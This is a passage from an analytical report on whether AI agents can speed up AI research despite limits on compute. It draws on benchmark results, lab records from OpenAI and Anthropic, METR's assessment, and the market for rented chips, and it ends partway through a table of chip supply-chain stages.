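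On these tasks, the experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach equivalent scores (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the same were true of a whole lab's research, better judgment would soon increase what the lab could learn from its experiments more than any plausible increase in its share of the world's chips would.

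The models' final scores have improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the units of the scores differ from task to task. But they suggest that the speed at which models reach an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with a component that did not already exist in the research literature. The human experts produced none either, which weakens this as evidence against AI creativity. A limit of forty hours on one chip may favor combining known methods, for both people and models.

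In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 20 hours to make training programs faster. On new data, its programs reached the required quality 3.8 to 14.1 times as fast as standard ones that the team had tuned. In one test, the standard program took 54 minutes and the agent's took less than four. The agent's program was only 3.5 times as fast in that test as torchtitan, a more heavily optimized program.

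Returns diminished in that search. Early changes to how the program packed data and used the chip made training 5.2 times as fast on the data used during the search, and all later changes raised this only to 7.0 times. But returns do not always fall steadily. In a search on a consumer graphics card, the speedup rose from 7 to 30 to 44 times, though the last figure fell to 11.6 on new data. METR's finding that people overtake agents on large budgets also suggests diminishing returns.

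These speedups probably overstate what a leading lab would gain. The experiments adapted small, already trained models, and a lab's engineers will have made many of the same improvements to their most expensive runs. Searching for a faster program also uses chip time, which the lab recovers only if it reuses the program often enough.

AI models that are weak researchers can waste a fixed compute budget. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had 50 experiments to improve a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters, and each training run could last up to 20 minutes. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments without calculating the score correctly, and found the mistake only after using up its budget. Running thousands of copies of such a model would have increased the number of chips needed.

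### Whether agents run short of thinking or chips

*Athanor* (2026) describes a research project in which agents improved an already trained model at a cost of about $11,800. Chips for the experiments accounted for 91 percent of the cost and the agents' thinking for 9 percent. The agents spent 87 percent of the time waiting for experiments to finish. If they had thought instantly and for free, the project would have cost only about 9 percent less with the same experiments, and finished at most about 9 percent sooner.

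Compute made up a much smaller share of the cost in TasteVal. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which 40 hours on an H100 accounted for at most $100, or about 35 percent. If these shares are used as the weight on compute in the growth models, with a ρ of −0.2, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 1.6-fold at 91 percent, but about 180-fold at 35 percent. Neither project tried to find the most efficient mix of compute and thinking, so these are not estimates for a real lab, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of research.

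Agents can also replace some experiments with more reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53 percent higher, and the 95 percent interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. A lab could skip experiments whose results its models could reliably predict, but on the current trend, models would not close 90 percent of the gap until about 2030.

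Better management of chips would help less. In *ComputeWise* (2026), agents spent 52 percent of their chip time on necessary work and 22 percent on unnecessary work, and left the chips idle for the other 26 percent. Removing all the waste would therefore not quite double the useful work. Even that gain is probably too optimistic for most research, because *ComputeWise* used simulated chips and kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time.

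The agent tests also give quick, clear feedback that a lab often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the automatic score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A lab also runs many experiments in parallel and has to decide which small-scale successes to test with much more compute. An agent that picks whatever scores best after a short run could choose methods whose advantage shrinks at scale, like some of those that Sanderson and colleagues tested. None of these experiments gave agents a whole lab's chips and had them decide which methods to scale up.

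## Laboratory records: where compute goes and how fast research moves

A few leading labs have begun to publish records of how they divide their chips between experiments, training and automated researchers, and of how fast their research moves. These records cover a whole lab, which no controlled experiment has done. But the labs choose what to release, and many things change at once, so the effect of compute is hard to isolate.

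### How labs divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues class the other 90 percent as experiment compute, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model. This includes small tests of ideas and large runs that OpenAI abandoned or did not release. Estimates from 2026 give similar ratios for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, so the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's budget.

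A lab that spends this way could make its final run ten times larger by putting all its research compute into it. None of these developers did, which suggests that they value what they learn from experiments. If automated researchers could get the same information from half the experiments, the lab would free 45 percent of its research compute, more than four times what it spends on final runs.

Until recently, most of what labs spent on thinking went to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labs spend efficiently, compute has about two thirds of the weight in research, which in the growth models is the less favorable case for an explosion.

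AI models now use some of the research chips as well. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, doubling about every four weeks, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it had reached 10 percent by July, it could have kept up that pace for only three more months before it reached 100 percent. OpenAI did not give the level, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it was still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

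### What spending on automated researchers reveals

A lab that allocates its chips well moves them between uses until an extra chip would be equally valuable in each. OpenAI's decision to give chips to automated researchers is evidence that it expected more from those researchers than from the experiments the chips could otherwise have run, though that expectation may be wrong.

The shift does not show that thinking can replace experiments. When thinking gets cheaper, a lab spends a larger share of its budget on it if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1. But thinking includes both human labor and AI models, so spending on AI can rise just because it replaces salaries. Suppose a lab spends $30 million on salaries and $70 million on experiments, then moves $10 million from salaries to AI models. AI spending rises from nothing to 10 percent of the budget, but thinking as a whole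 still takes 30 percent, as it would if σ were 1. To learn about σ, outsiders would need to compare the total spent on salaries and AI models with spending on experiments.

The use of agents has grown fast. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI reported in November that the median was $2,400 by October. In August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they ran for less total time than people worked.

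A security measure at OpenAI in August incidentally tested whether chips were scarce. The company restricted where its Astra model could run, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent, so researchers had other uses ready for nearly every chip that became free. OpenAI did not measure how valuable those uses were.

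OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its compute had grown significantly too, so it is unclear from the record how many of the extra experiments came from AI labor.

Agents still do some research tasks much better than others. In October they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, double the figure for March. They succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed at 75 percent of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Earlier in the year, more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

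### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and also interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

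The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two.

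METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic changed its methods in the same way OpenAI had a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have been the reason. Epoch AI found that this earlier speedup coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute. The rival explanation fits METR's view of late 2025, but METR says that AI is the main reason progress is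 *still* fast, and its reasons for saying so are redacted.

### AI labor or more chips for experiments?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but most research compute goes to experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

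software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies a lab's labor by ten and the lab also multiplies its research compute by ten, progress becomes ten times as fast, with 55 percent of the speedup attributed to AI labor and the rest to added compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labor and 36 percent to added compute. With no added compute, the same tenfold rise in labor would make progress only 3.5 times as fast.

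Some of the staff METR interviewed describe such a shift. One reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". But the calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the lab the same as the last. Tadepalli finds that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute for AI labor to get 80 percent of the joint credit.

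Costs may well have risen that steeply. Anthropic already used most of its compute for research and training in 2025, so it could not have doubled its research compute by taking chips from customers. Its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so expanding research compute fourfold would have required a proportional share of all the compute it bought. A tenfold expansion was not possible. Compute growth can also explain an acceleration only if it exceeded the earlier trend. AI labor's share is therefore probably more than 44 percent, but outsiders cannot tell how much more without Anthropic's figures for experiment compute.

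METR also found no obvious bottleneck, including in experiment compute, that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli interprets this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding research chips. The finding is therefore reassuring for a lab whose chip supply is growing fast, but it provides little evidence about a lab whose supply has stopped growing.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

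Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell at a rate of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

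The new rate could reflect better algorithms, larger training runs or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use a stock of chips it had not yet put into large runs. A lab can use up such a backlog only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently. Both explanations could be true of OpenAI, and knowing the training compute of each model would help to show how much each contributed.

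Loss also doesn't reflect much of what labs do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, 22 points equals about a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also warned that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.

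The opposite mismatch has appeared in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in trend, but two capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

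### From faster tasks to faster progress

Some researchers estimate that AI speeds them up by much more than METR's factor of two. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, The Decoder reports. By autumn, staff were informally reporting a factor of about twelve with internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A METR survey of technical workers found a factor of 1.4 to 2.

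These answers are unreliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers. In a 2025 trial, AI made experienced programmers slower. Counts of lines of code are also unreliable. Anthropic reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A July note from METR (2026) gives two possible reasons. AI may write more than twice as much code for the same function, and some of the new code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

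Even an accurate figure for the speedup on one task would overstate the gain in overall progress. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 56 percent of a week, so output rises only 1.8-fold. If coding took no time, output would only double.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of capability progress takes about ten times the labor. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one. Software progress must therefore become three times as fast (Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3). If labor and experiment compute have equal weights and σ is 1, that takes nine times the labor.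 Ideas also get harder to find sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten.

In the July note, Thomas Kwa puts the requirement at only about 3.5 times, but he seems to be describing a smaller gain. In Greenblatt's formula, 3.5 times the labor doubles the speed of *software* progress, so overall progress is less than twice as fast.

The same calculation can test values of σ. The table shows how much labor a lab would need to triple the pace of software progress if its experiment compute kept growing at the old rate.

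| ρ | σ | Labor needed, equal weights | Labor needed if compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 times | 27 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 12 times | 88 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 22 times | impossible |
| −1 | 0.50 | impossible | impossible |

If AI labor alone doubled Anthropic's overall progress, then σ is well above 0.5, and the reported twelvefold gain fits a σ between about 0.8 and 1 with equal weights. But this conclusion depends heavily on the doubling. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, which METR would not find surprising, software progress needed to be only 1.6 times as fast. With equal weights, four times the labor could achieve that even at a σ of 0.5. Extra chips for experiments would reduce the labor needed.

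Forecasters did not expect progress to speed up this soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Newer forecasts are much bolder. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027, though the data come from a period when the lab's supply of chips grew quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

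### The 15 percent test after the autumn data

Cunningham and colleagues base their 15 percent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration on past data, in which each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index took about 15 percent more effective compute. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so 15 percent more effort eventually yields about 15 percent more efficiency, enough to gain another point.

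This threshold and the 9 percent measured to mid-2026 could both change a lot. The tripling of efficiency refers to pretraining, and one estimate for the whole training process is a tenfold gain per year. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the measured 9 percent would exceed. But the 9 percent is based on a fourfold gain in engineers' output. If labor has half the weight in research effort, effort rose by only about 4 percent per point.

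METR's data allow another estimate, which does not rely on staff surveys. Let k be the measured return divided by the threshold above which acceleration sustains itself. An initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of k, then k², and so on. When k is below 1, these gains add up to 1/(1−k), and a lab whose chips and staff keep growing as before settles at that multiple of its old pace.

| Pace relative to the old one | k | Rise in research effort per point, for a 15% threshold |
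|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (a low figure METR finds plausible) | 0.23 | 3.5% |
| 1.4 (44 percent of the measured acceleration) | 0.28 | 4% |
| 1.7 (80 percent of it) | 0.42 | 6% |
| 2 (METR's headline estimate) | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| 3 (a high figure METR finds plausible) | 0.67 | 10% |

The autumn acceleration is therefore what a feedback loop *below* the threshold would produce, and it roughly agrees with the earlier figure of 9 percent. The staff reports also support this. Based on the trend that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) takes from METR's graph, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, or about 17 points between March and October. If AI's reported effect on staff output grew from fourfold to twelvefold over those months, it grew by 7 percent per point.

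This estimate assumes that the pace has settled, and it may not have. Feedback takes months to work through a lab, and a lab with k above 1 would also reach a doubled pace before speeding up further. A year of noisy scores can't show whether a lab has settled at that pace or is still accelerating. If the index starts to rise by clearly more than 29 points a year without chips expanding faster, k is higher than the table implies.

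The distinction matters greatly for a lab that cannot get more chips. Suppose that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and that growth in staff and in experiment compute contributed equally to better algorithms. A lab that stops adding chips then loses three quarters of its old growth. With a k of 0.5, feedback doubles the remaining quarter, so progress eventually slows to half its old pace, whereas the same feedback doubles the pace of a lab that keeps adding chips. With a k of 0.8, the lab without new chips would settle slightly above its old pace. With a k above 1, it could accelerate until a shortage of experiments pushed k back down.

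## Market evidence on whether a leader can outbid its rivals

A lab that runs short of chips for research can try to rent more, and being ahead should help it outbid rivals. If customers pay more for its models, it earns more from each chip than a rival would, so it can offer a higher rent. More efficient algorithms have the same effect if the lab can sell the extra output. If it can't, because customers want no more or competition pushes the price down, the lab needs fewer chips and has no reason to bid more for them.

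### Two labs bidding for a million chips

Suppose the world has a million chips and two labs each rent half of them at $2 an hour per chip. A lab with k chips has revenue of a√k dollars an hour, where a measures how good its models are, so quadrupling its chips doubles its revenue. At first, each lab has revenue of $2 million an hour and pays $1 million in rent, but then one lab's models improve and its a doubles.

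Each lab keeps renting until one more chip would earn only its rent. An extra chip earns a/(2√k), and both labs pay the same rent, so

k₁/k₂ = (a₁/a₂)².

The leader therefore ends up with four times as many chips as its rival. The rent and the number of chips each lab gets depend on how supply responds. Profit in the table is hourly revenue minus rent.

| Supply of chips | Rent per chip-hour | Leader's chips | Rival's chips | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
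|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $2.00 | 500,000 | 500,000 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Fixed | $3.16 | 800,000 | 200,000 | $2.5m | $0.6m |
| Grows in proportion to rent | $2.71 | 1,090,000 | 270,000 | $2.9m | $0.7m |
| Unlimited at $2 | $2.00 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | $4.0m | $1.0m |

When supply is fixed, the leader's gain leaves the rival with 300,000 fewer chips and cuts its profit by more than a third. Chip owners collect 58 percent more rent, most of it from the leader. When supply is unlimited, the leader's extra chips are all new ones and the rival loses nothing. More chip production therefore protects the rival's research, but the leader's share is 80 percent in every case.

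The 80 percent figure depends on how quickly returns diminish. If every doubling of chips added the same amount of revenue, the leader would get only two thirds of the chips. A real leader would also bid against many buyers. If it started with 10 percent of the world's chips and doubled its *a*, it would reach 31 percent under the square-root assumption and 18 percent under the other. To reach half, it would have to raise its *a* threefold under the square-root assumption or ninefold under the other, while everyone else's stayed the same. All of these figures assume that every chip comes up for rent at once.

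### Anthropic's purchases in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough in 2026 to test this argument. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that it rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. The fastest growth came early in 2026, when annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

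In April, Anthropic agreed with Google and the chip designer Broadcom on several gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Amazon valued that deal at more than $100 billion over ten years. Anthropic also added CoreWeave as a supplier that month. By November, it had committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

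Most of this capacity was months or years away, but Anthropic needed chips immediately. When it announced the Amazon deal, Anthropic acknowledged that growth had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours.

The quickest new supply of compute came from a competitor. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's xAI had built before becoming part of SpaceX. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. Epoch AI notes that the yearly rent of $15 billion was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025.

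The two companies then enlarged the deal again. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, according to a comparison of their filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expected full delivery in December. Payments could total $120.5 billion by 2029, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

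### Chip rental prices

By May 2026, the hourly rent for an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year. Rents would normally fall as chips age, because newer chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The world's stock of compute was also roughly tripling annually, so demand must have grown very fast. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Newer figures come from different measures, so they don't form a single series. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell chips cost $9.52 and $10.85 an hour, respectively, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 counts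 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so its price is about $3.80 an hour per H100-equivalent.

Anthropic may have paid SpaceX more than the market rate, as Epoch AI suspects, but the size of any premium is hard to establish. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, which works out to $5.30 an hour per chip. If the roughly 105,000 chips outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, the rent was only about $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, close to the October rental price of an H100.

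Supply also grew. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. Prices and the number of chips both rose, so the market resembled the third row of the table more than the second.

Higher prices could reflect demand from several buyers rather than one leader outbidding everyone else. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI thinks demand for open models may also have surged. The price data fit two rich labs outbidding smaller buyers at least as well as one lab outbidding its closest rival. OpenAI's spending also shows that a lab can bid with investors' money as well as revenue, so a rival whose chips earn less can keep up for as long as investors expect it to recover.

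### How much Anthropic's revenue bought

In the worked example, a lab always earns $2 for each dollar of rent, because it keeps adding chips until the last one barely pays for itself. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, by contrast, rose from about 50 cents in the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on compute (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), to just over $2 by the second quarter of 2026. Some of the early spending was on research that paid off later, but the steep rise and the unreliable service suggest that Anthropic would have rented many more chips if it could have got them.

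Anthropic got more compute in the third quarter, but at a high price. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's compute spending rose 77 percent to $9.9 billion while revenue rose 47 percent. Compute spending grew by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or $1.26 of added revenue for each added dollar of compute. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute was under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The company went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss, though $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program also contributed.

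In the same quarter, SpaceX collected about $5.0 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX also reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits to its AI business. As in the example, the owner of the chips received much of what the faster-growing lab gained from its better models.

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold over the year, while its share of the world's compute probably rose by about half, by the rough estimate given earlier. So a developer can gain share by outbidding its rivals, but even with this revenue growth Anthropic gained it slowly. The test is imperfect because Anthropic had not fully automated its research and OpenAI was growing almost as fast. A lab with a much larger lead might be willing to pay several times the market rent for compute.

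### Contracts, construction and finance

Long contracts limit how many chips a leader can bid for. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reportedly rented 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years for about $7 billion (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That is $1.60 per chip per hour, about 43 percent below standard H100 rates, though neither company has said which chips they are. A higher bid from Anthropic would not change the price Tencent pays under this contract.

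Such a contract protects a rival's budget, but the rival may still be tempted to sublet. Suppose the rival in the fixed-supply example had locked in all 500,000 of its chips at $2. Subletting 300,000 of them to the leader at $3.16 would earn it $1.2 million an hour, compared with $1.0 million if it kept them all. The leader would still get its 80 percent, but the rival would profit from the higher rent. Keeping all the chips would cost the rival only $0.2 million an hour, a modest amount to pay to stay competitive.

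New chips are easier for a leader to get because nobody is using them yet, but they need buildings and power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its commitments of all kinds at $900.9 billion by November, but only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in that year. It would have to cover the remaining $30 billion or so with new deals, probably at short notice and high prices.

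Finance has not been the main obstacle so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the chip loans, most of them at 5.75 percent interest, while lenders without a guarantee demanded 8.5 percent. Google partly guaranteed the rent on the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading labs' compute growth.

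That conclusion seems right for Anthropic in 2026, but the cheap loans depended on guarantees from suppliers, one of which, Google, also competes with Anthropic. Credit may have tightened since. In October, Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX competes with many of those companies. But Anthropic also warned investors that its suppliers' funding problems could delay or reduce the capacity they had promised. About $213.8 billion of its commitments could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier securing financing, facilities or permits.

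Bidding heavily for compute also puts the leader at financial risk if its lead slips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes minimum payments to the three large cloud companies even if it uses less capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. This risk is real because leads have changed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, after users disliked several of its models.

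### Why a rival would rent out its chips

A chip owner with its own AI lab can use its chips or rent them out. Suppose a chip would earn $3 an hour running the owner's models and $5 an hour in rent. Renting it out is better unless helping a competitor costs the owner more than $2 an hour in lost business. SpaceX seems to have chosen to rent out all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

The damage from any one rental can look small. If SpaceX had refused, Anthropic could have looked for chips elsewhere, so SpaceX would have lost the rent without reducing Anthropic's compute by the full amount it withheld. Many small owners would each reason this way, and together they could supply a leader that all of them would prefer to stop. A few large owners are better placed to refuse, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

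Google is the most important of these. It can pay for its own expansion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting because Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns investors that suppliers who also compete with it may "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun leasing chips in its own data centers to depend less on these suppliers, but it still needs partners to build and run the centers.

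But Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they gain when it does. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more in financing. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, to be released in steps as Anthropic meets targets for using compute. A supplier with a 12 percent stake recovers only 12 cents of each dollar of value that moves from its own business to Anthropic, so the stakes alone would not make Google or Amazon give up their own labs' chips. The stakes do make it easier for them to sell Anthropic capacity that those labs do not urgently need.

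The 90-day exit also protects SpaceX. Musk wrote that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models. From 2027, Anthropic could lose this capacity within about three months if SpaceX decided that Anthropic had become too dangerous a competitor. A leader that rents chips from its rivals can grow quickly while they see it as a customer, but it may lose those chips when its lead becomes obvious.

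### Earning revenue or doing research

A lab needs revenue to outbid its rivals, but chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on compute for all purposes. If half of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent on serving them earned $3.44. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to research would then give up enough revenue to rent more than three times as much compute later.

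Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the later chips would arrive. A lab that can rent more chips within weeks gets more research done by serving customers and spending the proceeds on them. If delivery takes a year and the lab's lead will last only six months, the lab gains more by using its present chips for research. A lab could also free some chips without losing much income by cutting its least profitable work first. The compute that Anthropic added in the third quarter, for example, earned only $1.26 per dollar.

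A rich lab could stop serving customers for a while. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, which would cover its contracted compute bills for nearly two years at the rate due up to September 2027, leaving aside salaries and other costs. But expanding would be harder without customers. Part of Google's promised financing depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Broadcom told regulators that Anthropic's use of about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 depends on its "continued commercial success", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

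A lab that expects a race of several years therefore has good reason to keep selling its models. A lab that expects to automate its research within months could instead withdraw them and use nearly all its chips to develop the next generation. If half its chips had been serving customers, this would immediately double its research compute without requiring it to outbid anyone, but it could do this only once.

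## Contracts that reserve or lock up chip supply

Labs that are outbid for rented chips can bid again later, but a contract further up the supply chain can determine who gets chips before they are made. If a leading lab, or a chip company working with it, reserved the output of a supplier that every developer depends on, rival labs might be unable to buy chips even if they had plenty of money.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

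| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers draw up the processor | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Wafer fabrication | A factory makes the circuits on discs of silicon | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| Memory | Other factories make the chips that hold a model's data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Substrates | Small boards connect the processor to the rest of the server | Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
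| Advanced packaging | A plant joins the processor and its memory into one unit | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor |
| Data centers | Builders provide land, power and a shell | Many |

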